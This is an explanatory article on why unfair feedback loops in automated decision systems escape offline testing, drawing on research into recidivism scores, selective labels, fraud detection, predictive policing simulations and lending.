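# Why unfair feedback loops are hard to detect before deployment, and what the recidivism and advertising cases show

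## What is a feedback loop, and when does it make a system unfair?

Automated decision systems estimate something about a person, such as the chance that a borrower will default or that a defendant will commit another crime, and someone then acts on the estimate. A feedback loop arises when that action changes the person or their records in a way that affects the system's later estimates. The loop can make a system unfair even if it looked fair when it was deployed, and it can make a small unfairness larger.

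The usual example of a feedback loop comes from criminal justice. US courts consult recidivism scores, which are statistical estimates of how likely a person is to offend again, when they decide on bail, sentences and parole. Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, describes how such a score could affect the same person's later scores. A high score can lead to a longer sentence, imprisonment makes job loss and financial trouble more likely, and those troubles raise the next score. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) argues, based on a literature review, that fairness is an inherently social concept. The example fits this view because two of the three steps happen outside the software, in a courtroom and in a labour market. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, note that a loop's effects may become observable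 only after a model has been in use for some time. Another common example is online job advertising, where who sees a job ad would affect who clicks on it, and who clicks would affect who sees the next one. Whether the evidence in either case shows a loop depends on the criteria for one, which the examples alone leave vague.

### The links of a loop

A feedback loop requires three links. The system's output must change how somebody treats a person, the treatment must change that person or the records about them, and the changed data must alter a later output.

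Any of these links can fail in the recidivism case. A judge considers the score alongside much other information and may disregard it. A longer sentence may barely change some people's income. The last link fails if the next assessment uses nothing that the sentence affected, but that is unlikely because, as Laufer points out, every major risk assessment tool uses criminal history. The Public Safety Assessment, a US tool for decisions before trial, adds points for earlier convictions. So the loop can close even with a fixed formula, as long as the same person is assessed again with a record that an earlier decision helped to shape. It can also close through retraining, if the treatment changes outcomes for many people and those outcomes enter the data for the next version of the model, which then scores other people differently.

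*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) applies older engineering terms to automated decisions. In an open-loop system, signals run only from input to output, while in a closed-loop system the output returns as an input to one or more of the system's parts. A heater on a timer is open-loop, but a heater with a thermostat is closed-loop because its heat changes the reading that switches it on and off. A system can be updated regularly and still be open-loop. If a forecaster retrains a weather model every night on fresh measurements, the model keeps changing, but its forecasts do not affect the weather. Pagan and colleagues class a system like this, where new data arrive regardless of the decisions, as an open loop with memory.

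A related term is performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the distribution of the data it is about. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a shift in the data that results solely from a model's deployment. Performative prediction can lead to a feedback loop but is not one by itself. Some of the studies surveyed in the paper examine a single step of feedback, in which researchers ask how a population responds to a decision rule but do not update the model. Such studies can establish that the rule changes people, but not whether those changes go on to affect the model.

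### The group condition

Nothing about a loop makes it unfair between groups by itself, and Laufer's simulation is a good demonstration. He modelled a lifetime of risk assessments as draws from an urn. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. At each assessment someone draws a ball at random and returns it together with *k* more of the same colour. Blue stands for a high-risk classification, so the share of blue balls is the person's chance of a high-risk classification next time:

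chance after one blue draw = (1 + *k*) / (2 + *k*)

The number *k* measures how strongly one decision affects the next. Every defendant starts with a 50% chance of being classified as high-risk. With *k* = 0.1, a first high-risk classification raises that chance to about 52%, and even after many assessments people stay near 50%. With *k* = 10, a first high-risk classification raises it to 92% and a first low-risk one lowers it to 8%. In the long run, defendants who started out identical mostly end up with chances near 0% or 100%.

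That loop is complete and its effects are severe, but it doesn't involve groups. It is arguably unjust anyway, since only chance separated these people. The complaint in most of the literature is narrower: the loop affects groups differently, and those groups differ in race, sex or some other attribute that the law or common morality protects. The difference can arise at any step. A tool may give one group higher scores from the start. The same sentence may harm one group more than another. Laufer cites a report by the Prison Policy Initiative, a US research group, which put unemployment among formerly incarcerated people above 27% and found particularly strong effects on the job prospects of women of colour. Or police may arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, so people who behaved the same way end up with different records.

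A claim that a loop affects groups differently has to specify a measure. The simplest is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives a given decision, here the label "high risk". The false positive rate is the share of people labelled high risk among those who do *not* go on to reoffend. A tool is calibrated if its risk scores match the observed rates in each group, so that about 30% of the people given a risk of 30% have the predicted outcome.

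An invented example shows how these can differ. Suppose a tool gives only two scores, 60% and 20%, and labels 60% high risk. Each of the two groups has 1,000 people, and the scores are exactly calibrated for both.

| | Group B | Group A | Group A after a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 60% | 200 | 500 | 600 |
| People with a score of 20% | 800 | 500 | 400 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 50% | 60% |
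| False positive rate | 11% | 33% | 43% |
| Calibrated? | yes | yes | yes |

Before any loop has run, the tool satisfies calibration and fails the other two measures. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the corresponding families of fairness criteria and the impossibility theorems, which show that no tool can meet all the criteria at once when groups differ in their underlying rates and prediction is imperfect. The best-known dispute in the field is about this conflict. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial recidivism tool, wrongly classed Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants, which is a gap in false positive rates.

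The last column matters more for loops. Suppose that harsh treatment damages the prospects of 100 people in group A who would otherwise have had the lower score, so that they now score 60% and reoffend at that rate. The gap in selection rates grows from 30 points to 40, but the scores remain perfectly calibrated because the system has raised these people's reoffending rate to match their new score. Someone who monitored only calibration would find no problem. A claim that a loop has made a system unfair therefore needs to specify which measure of fairness it uses.

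### Where a decision can feed back

Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops by the part of the system that the decision affects, and they checked this classification against 24 papers on the subject.

A *sampling* loop changes which people the system is used on. Voice assistants understand non-native speakers less well, so some of those speakers stop using them. Later recordings then come mostly from native speakers, and the next model suits native speakers even better. In an *individual* loop, the decision changes the person. For example, a news recommender may shift its readers' political opinions and then recommend articles that suit their new opinions. In a *feature* loop, only the recorded characteristic has to change. When a borrower repays a loan, their credit score rises whether or not they have become more reliable.

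In an *outcome* loop, the decision changes the event that the system predicts. A lender who sees a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. This becomes a loop only if the defaults enter the data that developers use to retrain or test the model. Finally, in a *machine learning (ML) model* loop, the decision determines which cases become training data. For example, an employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them. Statisticians call this problem selective labels.

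Distinguishing the types of feedback loop is useful because they cause different problems. Sampling and ML model loops affect representation, so the data stop resembling the population. Feature and outcome loops affect measurement, so the recorded values may drift further from what they are supposed to capture, possibly more for one group than another. Individual loops produce what Pagan and colleagues call historical bias, which is awkward for an auditor because every record accurately describes people whom earlier decisions have already harmed.

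Real systems mix these types. In the recidivism example, losing income changes a person's actual circumstances and, once recorded in their file, also changes a feature. If prison itself makes a new offence more likely, there is also an outcome loop. The court cannot observe whether someone it detained would have offended if released, which creates a selective labels problem. People may also respond deliberately, like the applicant who drills for an admissions test without becoming better prepared for college. Pagan and colleagues call such loops adversarial.

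### Loops that reduce bias

Some feedback loops can correct a bias in the data they start with. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups and a recommender that decided who would see a particular item. In their feature-loop experiment, the groups were equally interested in the item on average, but the platform's starting data understated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round of recommendations added data on what users clicked, which moved the records towards their real interests, and after 50,000 steps the understatement was gone. This correction depends on the new data being accurate. Arrest records would not meet that condition if they mostly reflect where the police patrol.

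With a sampling loop, the same platform had the opposite result. The second group was less interested on average, users who got no recommendation left, and new users tended to belong to whichever group was already larger. The groups started with 496 and 504 members, and after 10,000 steps the second group had 89.

Fybish and Susnjak give two hospital examples that show a similar contrast. A model that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted can prompt follow-up care that keeps them out of hospital, which makes the prediction less likely to come true. A model that predicts death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. Engineers would call the first loop balancing, or "negative", and the second reinforcing, or "positive". The term "negative" can be confusing because other writers use it to mean harmful. Pagan and colleagues found that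 an earlier survey called the recidivism loop negative, although it is reinforcing. A balancing loop can still be unfair between groups, for example if only some patients can get to the follow-up appointments.

### What people mistake for a loop

A feedback loop is different from biased training data, the problem people most often confuse it with. A model that learns from skewed arrest records is biased from its first day, and it may stay equally biased for years without any loop. A loop can also produce an imbalance without biased starting data. In the sampling simulation, the two groups began almost equal in number and the imbalance came from the way the system ran, so cleaner data at the start would not have prevented it.

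A disparity, meaning a measured difference between groups at one time, is not a loop either. For example, *Monocultural Biases* (2026) audited hiring decisions by language models from ten providers. It reports that rates of systemic exclusion, where the same biases shut workers out across the labour market, ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. This is a serious finding about the models' outputs, but the audit used test prompts, so there were no rejected applicants whose later records could reach a later model. Baumann makes the general point that measuring a disparity reveals little about why it occurs or how it will develop.

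Evidence for one part of a feedback loop can also be mistaken for evidence of the whole loop. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes a "vicious loop" in which biased outputs shape human decisions and the results flow back into training data. Its evidence for the first part includes hiring experiments in which participants working with a moderately biased system mirrored its racial preferences almost exactly. It is plausible that such decisions then bias the next model, but those experiments did not measure this.

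That leaves drift, which is any change over time in the data a model receives. Fybish and Susnjak separate drift that a model causes from drift with an outside cause, such as an ageing population, which changes a hospital's patients whatever software the hospital runs. They call model-caused change "endogenous", whereas Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, use "endogenous drift" for a change in how one variable in the data affects another, whatever caused it. Both groups agree that the cause matters, and Barboza and colleagues warn that changes with quite different causes may look the same in the overall distribution of the data. According to Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, standard drift detectors can show that the data have changed but not whether the model changed them.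 If a hospital's patients grow older while its readmission model is also preventing readmissions, the records will show only the net change.

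## Why can a test on past data not show the loop?

Developers usually test a model on held-out data before they launch it. They split their past records at random, fit the model on one part, and compare its predictions with the known outcomes in the other. For a recidivism model, they can check whether the scores are calibrated for each group and compare the groups' error rates. This form of offline evaluation is good at catching a model that has merely memorised its training records.

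The result of a test on past data carries over to new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. Fybish and Susnjak describe this as an assumption of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known outcomes. Under this assumption, the distribution is fixed, so predictions cannot alter it. A recession can break the assumption for any model, and so can judges or lenders when they act on a model's predictions.

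### Ordinary and performative risk

Statisticians summarise a model's errors as its risk, which means its average loss. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, contrast the ordinary version with one that allows for the model's own influence:

ordinary risk: R(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D

performative risk: PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each case z consists of a person's features and their outcome. The loss ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, for example the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the person reoffends, 0 if not). E is the average over cases. D is one fixed distribution of cases, whereas D(θ) is the distribution that results once people use the model θ to make decisions, so each possible model has its own D(θ).

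A held-out test estimates the ordinary risk. The past records date from when judges decided alone or with an earlier model, so the test measures the new model's loss on cases that the old way of deciding produced.

A coin-flip example from the same paper shows how the two risks can differ. Each case has a feature x, either +1 or −1. The model predicts the outcome with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, where μ is the feature's own effect and ε is how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. Suppose μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. Before launch, no prediction influences the outcome, so it occurs in 70% of cases with x = +1 and 30% of cases with x = −1. The best model for those data has θ = 0.2 and predicts exactly 70% and 30%. Once the model is in use, the true rates move to 75% and 25%.

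This model has an average squared loss of 0.21 on the held-out test, but its performative risk is only 0.19. Its predictions are now five points off, yet the loss has fallen because the model has made the outcomes more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Minimising performative risk would not solve this. In the example, the minimum is at θ = 0.4, where the model predicts 90% for cases that have the outcome 80% of the time. This exaggeration lowers the loss by pushing the outcomes further apart.

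Developers can't calculate performative risk before launch because they don't know D(θ), which depends on how judges respond to the scores, what their decisions do to people, and which of the consequences end up in the records. In causal inference terms, D(θ) describes the world after an intervention, so collecting more records from before the intervention improves the estimate of D but adds no information about D(θ). Developers can guess at D(θ) with a simulator, but they have to deploy the model to observe it.

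### A calibrated model and a growing gap

Suppose group A reoffends at a rate of 35% and group B at 30%, and a model predicts exactly those rates. A court treats anyone with a predicted risk above 33% more harshly, which means everyone in group A and nobody in group B. Some people lose their jobs and homes because of the harsher treatment, and group A's reoffending rate rises to 41%. The developers then retrain the model on the new records.

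| | Group B | Group A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate before launch | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| First model's prediction | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| Treatment with a cutoff at 33% | standard | harsher | |
| Reoffending rate after launch | 30% | 41% | 11 points |
| Retrained model's prediction | 30% | 41% | 11 points |

The first model passes its held-out test because it predicts 35% for group A, and 35% of group A's held-out members reoffended. The retrained model also passes, because its predicted rate and the observed rate are both 41%. Each test compares a model's predictions with records from the same period as its training data, and neither test measures what group A's rate would have been under standard treatment. The retrained model would also have passed if the treatment had lowered the rate to 30%.

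The first model predicted that 35% of group A would reoffend, and 41% did after launch. Comparing these figures would have exposed the change. But someone has to check the old model against the new outcomes, and retraining removes the discrepancy by replacing the old prediction. Perdomo and colleagues point out that a model's influence on its own data looks like ordinary drift to people who ignore that influence, so they retrain, which is the routine response to drift. Even the six-point discrepancy wouldn't establish the cause, since a recession that hit group A harder could have produced the same numbers.

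In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because a public forecast can defeat itself. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves something close to the opposite for predictions that affect outcomes but not features. An algorithm can always find a predictor that is calibrated on the outcomes it influences, including within many subgroups at once. Someone who saw only the resulting data might conclude that the predictor was very good and had no influence on the outcomes.

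A well-calibrated model may still be very bad. Imagine an extreme case in which whatever probability a model predicts becomes the true one. If the model predicts a 50% chance of reoffending for everyone, half of them reoffend, and if it predicts 0%, nobody does. Both predictions are perfectly calibrated, so calibration gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Good accuracy alongside harm

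Medical researchers have worked out in some detail how a model can harm people and still look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) uses as its main example a hypothetical medical centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour has been growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the model predicts a poor outlook for them and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds the treatment from the patients it would have helped and continues to give it to patients who don't benefit.

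Survival among the untreated patients falls, in line with the model's prediction that it would be low. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who survived above a randomly chosen patient who died. The AUC rises in this example because the two kinds of patient now differ more. In the invented court example, if the groups are the same size, the AUC for predicting reoffending also rises, from 0.53 to 0.56, when group A's rate goes from 35% to 41%.

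A rising AUC can mean that some patients have got worse or that some have got better, depending on how doctors treated them before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simple setting in which doctors used to treat everyone or no one and now treat only one of two types of patient. If they used to treat everyone and now treat only those with a good outlook, a higher AUC means that the others have got worse. If they used to treat no one, the same rise means that the patients with a good outlook have got better. Some beneficial policies also lower the AUC, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw one. These results come from mathematical analysis and simulations, not patient data. In some of the simulations, harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

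Calibration is more informative here, provided that nobody retrains the model. In the same setting, if a model is calibrated on the historical data and remains calibrated after launch, its use has changed no outcomes. Either the treatments stayed the same or they changed only for patients on whom treatment had no effect. This is consistent with Perdomo's proof that a predictor can influence outcomes and still be calibrated, because that predictor only has to match the outcomes after launch, whereas this theorem requires one model to match the outcomes both before and after. In the court example, neither model meets that requirement, since the first matches only the old outcomes and the retrained one matches only the new ones.

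So it is worth keeping the original model and checking its calibration on live data. However, the theorem assumes that patients differ in only one yes-or-no feature, so effects cannot cancel out. In a real system, the people who score 35% might include some whom the new treatment harmed and others whom it helped, and their average could stay at 35%.

Measures of fairness between groups can also change at launch, even if the population stays the same. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) shows this by keeping people's characteristics and their responses to treatment fixed, so that only the decisions change. Each group's selection rate stays the same because it doesn't depend on outcomes. Error rates and predictive values (the shares of positive and negative predictions that turn out to be right) do depend on outcomes, so they can change by different amounts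 in different groups.

Their example assumes that a low-income applicant has a 30% chance of becoming a homeowner without a loan and an 81% chance with one, and that lenders approve 30% of low-income applicants. A model predicts that low-income applicants will not become homeowners, and it is right about 55% of the time in both groups. Suppose that lenders, once they have the model, try to help the poorer group by approving 90% of its low-income applicants. The negative predictions would then be right only about 24% of the time for that group, but still 55% for the other. An auditor would find a new disparity, even though the poorer group would be better off.

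Mishler and Dalmasso recommend judging fairness by counterfactual outcomes, in this case whether a person would have become a homeowner without a loan. Lenders can change their approvals without changing the answer to that question. But the proof assumes that the people themselves stay the same, so it doesn't cover a loop in which a sentence makes someone lose their job and raises their risk at the next assessment. The method also requires outcomes that nobody has observed, such as whether an applicant who got a loan would have become a homeowner without it.

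### Selective labels

Courts learn only how released defendants behave, so selective labels are a problem for offline evaluation even if the model never influences anyone. *The Selective Labels Problem*, which named this difficulty, points out that the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. Judges try to release the people they consider safe, and they may rely on impressions from the hearing that are never recorded. A held-out test therefore covers only people whom judges considered safe enough to release.

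The gap affects only applicants who were refused. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it while consulting for a company that was considering machine learning for small loans. When the model refused someone the loan officers had accepted, the repayment records showed whether the refusal would have been right. When the model accepted someone the officers had refused, there had been no loan, so there was no repayment record to check. Statisticians can still calculate a best and a worst case by assuming first that all those refused applicants would have repaid, then that all of them would have defaulted. Suppose they make up 10% of all applicants, and both kinds of mistake count equally. The difference in error rate between the officers and the model is then uncertain by 20 percentage points, and more records from the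 same officers would not narrow that range.

In fraud detection, past data can be even more misleading, because companies sometimes use the model's own predictions in place of missing labels. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, examined more than 500,000 online applications to open an account at a large bank. If a model blocks an application, no account opens and nobody learns whether it was fraudulent. Companies commonly label such cases as fraud anyway and train later models on them. The researchers imitated this practice over four rounds, moving forward a month each time, and compared the apparent results with the real labels. In every round, they set the cutoff so that the model seemed to block 5% of legitimate applicants. The share of legitimate older applicants it actually blocked rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last.

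The gap between older and younger applicants widened as well. Each legitimate customer the model blocks is labelled as fraud, so the next model blocks more people like them, and those decisions look correct in the validation data. Using separate cutoffs for the two age groups equalised their apparent rates, but the real rates still tended to diverge. The experiment covered the whole loop, from output to treatment to records to later output, although the researchers ran it on past applications rather than inside a working bank. The number that a bank would normally monitor stayed at its target throughout.

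### Recovering the missing outcomes

Ordinary statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail with selective labels. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), they can fail even if the records contain everything the decision makers knew. A common correction gives extra weight to released people who resemble those detained. If judges detain every defendant of a certain kind, there are no similar released people to give extra weight to.

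*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) gets around this by using differences between judges. It studies 595,186 New York City bail cases from November 2008 to November 2013, in which 268 judges released 73% of defendants before trial. The outcome is pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. New York assigns judges to shifts by rotation, so defendants arrested at the same time and place get a strict or a lenient judge more or less by chance. The judges therefore see similar defendants but release different shares of them, so outcomes are known for a different share of each judge's defendants.

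For each judge, the researchers estimated the release rate and the rate of misconduct among the people released, separately for white and Black defendants. Misconduct was more common among people released by lenient judges, as one would expect if strict judges release only the safest defendants. The researchers then extended this trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. No outcomes would be missing for such a judge, so the end point of the trend is an estimate of the misconduct rate among all defendants. The estimates were 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants, a gap of 9 percentage points, compared with 6.6 points among the defendants whom judges actually released.

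The same method can show how an algorithm treats people whose outcomes are missing. The researchers trained a model on released defendants, without using race, and set its cutoff to recommend releasing 73% of all defendants. They estimated that 22.6% of white defendants would both be recommended for release and go on to commit misconduct, compared with 21.3% of Black defendants. Dividing these figures by each group's overall misconduct rate shows that, among defendants who would commit misconduct if released, the model recommended releasing about 65% of the white defendants and 49% of the Black defendants. The difference was much smaller among defendants who would not commit misconduct. Averaged over everyone, the model recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

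Selective labels had only a small effect on this measure, since an estimate based only on released defendants would have been 1.2 points lower. In a follow-up with a simpler kind of model, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) found that correcting for the missing outcomes reduced the model's mean squared error by about 12.5% but barely changed its discrimination. Most of the discrimination came from the inputs. For instance, Black defendants were more likely to have a previous felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and the model treated such convictions as a sign of risk. When the researchers removed these differences from the inputs, the disparity in scores disappeared and accuracy fell only slightly.

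This is good evidence that researchers can correct for the selective labels problem when cases are assigned almost at random. They still have to extend the trend accurately to judges who release everyone, and to assume that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release. An employer whose managers choose which applicants to interview could not use the method.

The correction also does not change the recorded outcomes. A new arrest counts as misconduct, so if the police arrest Black defendants more readily for the same conduct, the estimate of 43.6% includes that difference. Arnold and colleagues can remove disparities between people with the same *measured* potential for misconduct, but that measurement still depends on whom the police arrest.

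The method also does not provide D(θ). It estimates how New York's defendants would have behaved if judges had released them, given the lives and criminal records they already had. An algorithm that changed who went to jail could change those lives and records too. The New York data cover 367,434 people with an average of 1.6 cases each, so a defendant's criminal history in one case may already reflect a judge's decision in an earlier one.

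## How does a small difference between groups grow after deployment?

In the invented court example, harsher treatment widened the gap between two groups' reoffending rates from 5 points to 11 in a single round. Whether it keeps growing depends on how much of the gap carries over into the next round. A short recursion describes this:

gap next round = *m* × gap this round + *d*

Each round of the loop multiplies the existing gap by *m* and then adds *d*, a constant amount that doesn't depend on the gap. *d* may be above zero, for instance, because police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct. If *d* is zero, the gap shrinks toward zero when *m* is between 0 and 1, stays the same when *m* is 1, and grows when *m* is above 1. If *d* is positive, the gap settles at *d* / (1 − *m*) when *m* is below 1 and grows without limit otherwise.

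Four different futures fit the court example's first round equally well:

| *m* | *d* | At launch | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 5 | 11 | 11 | 11 | stays at 11 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 5 | 11 | 14 | 15.5 | settles at 17 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 17 | 23 | grows by 6 each round |
| 2.2 | 0 | 5 | 11 | 24 | 53 | reaches a ceiling |

The first row is arguably the most natural reading of that example. Group A already received the harsher treatment in round 1, and the retrained model keeps it above the cutoff, so its treatment doesn't change in round 2. The gap would grow further only if the harm built up or the court punished higher scores more severely. The last row can't continue for long because the next gap would be 117 points, so *m* has to fall eventually in a real loop.

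One round is even less informative when *m* is close to 1. A 5-point gap becomes 5.25 points if *m* is 1.05 and 4.75 points if *m* is 0.95, and sampling noise can easily hide a difference of half a point. After 20 rounds, the gaps would be about 13 points and 2 points, respectively.

### An urn model of police patrols

The recursion leaves open where *m* comes from. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, derive the growth from a mechanism. In predictive policing, software forecasts where crime will happen from past records, and the police patrol those places. The model has one officer and two areas, A and B. Like Laufer's model of repeated risk assessments, it uses an urn, but here the balls stand for crimes recorded in an area: red for A and black for B. Each day has four steps:

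1. **The draw.** A ball drawn at random determines where the officer goes, so an area with 60% of the balls has a 60% chance of a patrol.
2. **The patrol.** The officer visits that area and learns nothing about the other one.
3. **The recorded crime.** The officer encounters a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate, and records it.
4. **The added ball.** The drawn ball goes back into the urn, and a recorded crime adds another ball of the same colour.

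These assumptions are generous to the police, since officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

If both areas have the same crime rate, each should get half the patrols, but the long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour, every long-run share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With 60 red and 40 black balls, area A ends up with 60% of the patrols on average, give or take about 5 points. In the recursion, *m* is 1 and *d* is 0, so the average gap neither grows nor shrinks. New records never correct the old ones, because area A produces more records for as long as it gets more patrols.

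If the crime rates differ at all, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Suppose A's rate is 10% and B's is 11%, so B's correct share of patrols is 52.4%. When the urn is evenly split, the next ball added has a 52.4% chance of being black, which moves the urn slightly towards B. B then gets more patrols, and its higher crime rate applies to a larger starting share. At any split, the odds that the next ball added is black are 1.1 times the current odds of drawing a black one, so B's share tends to keep rising towards 100%, the only stable end point.

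However, the model can take a very long time to reach that end point. If it starts with 100 balls of each colour, its average path takes about 14,000 more recorded crimes to bring B's share to 60%. The shares diverge much faster if the system discards old records, because each new one then counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated this based on drug crime in Oakland, California, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing per round. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents, 609, to a randomly chosen area with 7. The estimated true rates were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, so the first area should have received 61% of the patrols. Within 1,000 simulated days, it was getting practically all of them.

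Police also learn about crimes from residents, who can report them whether or not an officer is nearby. Suppose reported and discovered crimes count equally and residents report at the true rate. The paper's formula then gives area B, with its 11% crime rate, a long-run share of 53.6%, slightly above the correct 52.4%. For the two Oakland areas, it gives about 66% instead of 61%. In this model, reports therefore greatly weaken the loop but don't remove the error.

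### The proposed correction

Ensign and colleagues' remedy adds one step. After the officer records a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. If *x* is area A's share of the urn, the chances of adding each colour are:

red: *x* × (A's crime rate) × (1 − *x*)

black: (1 − *x*) × (B's crime rate) × *x*

Both expressions contain *x*(1 − *x*), so the patrol shares cancel out and the balls accumulate in proportion to the crime rates. In practice, if an area gets 90% of the patrols, the department discards 90% of the crimes its officers discover there. It could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas. Reported crimes don't need this discount because they don't depend on where the officer went.

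The correction changes only the input data, so a police department could apply it without access to a vendor's code. Ensign and colleagues tested it on the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial forecasting system, in 300 simulated runs of one year each. Patrol shares fluctuated wildly between runs and did not settle at the right ratio until the correction was applied, after which they fluctuated noisily around that ratio. The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate. If they record more offences in one area for the same conduct, discarding records according to patrol frequency does not remove that bias.

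### From simulated patrols to real ones

The Oakland data came from a simulation that Kristian Lum and William Isaac published in 2016. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) explains its design. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's algorithm on police records of drug crime and compared its targets with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. To examine feedback, they then added a 20% chance that police would discover extra crimes in a targeted area. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the places it had already selected.

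Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the feedback result holds even if the estimates of drug use are wrong. This is correct, but the result depends on the 20% figure, which the researchers chose. The simulation shows how the algorithm responds to extra records, but not how many extra records real patrols produce. The news organisation The Markup (2021) also points out that the study did not use actual PredPol predictions. Neither the urn model nor the Oakland simulation is an observation of a feedback loop in a deployed system.

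Later simulations make the direction of the bias look less predictable. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive policing with hot spots policing, an older approach that uses simpler statistics to find areas with many recorded crimes. Both developed bias through feedback. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might have become the less fair of the two in a longer simulation. For example, after 15 rounds, a gap that starts at 2 points and grows by 10% a round overtakes one that starts at 4 points and grows by 5% a round. In some of the Baltimore runs, the loop sent a growing share of officers to white neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland.

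Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a field experiment in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a patrol map from either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests and crime inside the target areas both roughly doubled on algorithm days, and arrests per crime were similar or lower. PredPol's founders carried out this research, according to an article by The Markup republished by the AI Incident Database.

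This is useful evidence about the first link, from the system's output to the treatment of people, but weak evidence about growth over time. The algorithm was compared with analysts who used the same kind of crime history, so both methods could have shared a bias. The two methods' maps also alternated within the same divisions, so any records produced on the algorithm's days would probably have influenced the analysts' maps too. And the algorithm used reported burglaries and vehicle crimes, for which the urn model predicts a much weaker loop than for crimes that officers discover themselves.

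### Loans that lower a credit score

In the policing models, the gap grows because the records become less accurate. It can also grow because decisions change people's circumstances, even when those decisions are meant to help. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank that lends to two groups, one with lower average credit scores. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's score, and defaulting lowers it. The bank wants to maximise profit, but a fairness rule may restrict its choices.

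In the paper's simulation, repayment adds 75 points to a score and default subtracts 150. A loan therefore raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even at 80%. Borrowers between these two figures would benefit from a loan on average, but the bank has no reason to offer one. An invented disadvantaged group of 100 people illustrates the consequences:

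| Chance of repayment | People | Bank's expected result per loan (profit on a repaid loan = 1) | Expected change in borrower's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 75% | 30 | −0.25 | +18.75 |
| 50% | 50 | −1.5 | −37.5 |

Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to the first 20 people, and the group's average score rises by 10.5 points. If a rule leads the bank to lend to 50, the average rises by 16.1 points, the largest possible gain. Each loan beyond 50 does more harm than good on average. At 65 loans, the gain is back to 10.5 points, the same as without the rule. At 93 loans there is no gain, and at 100 the average ends 2.6 points below where it started.

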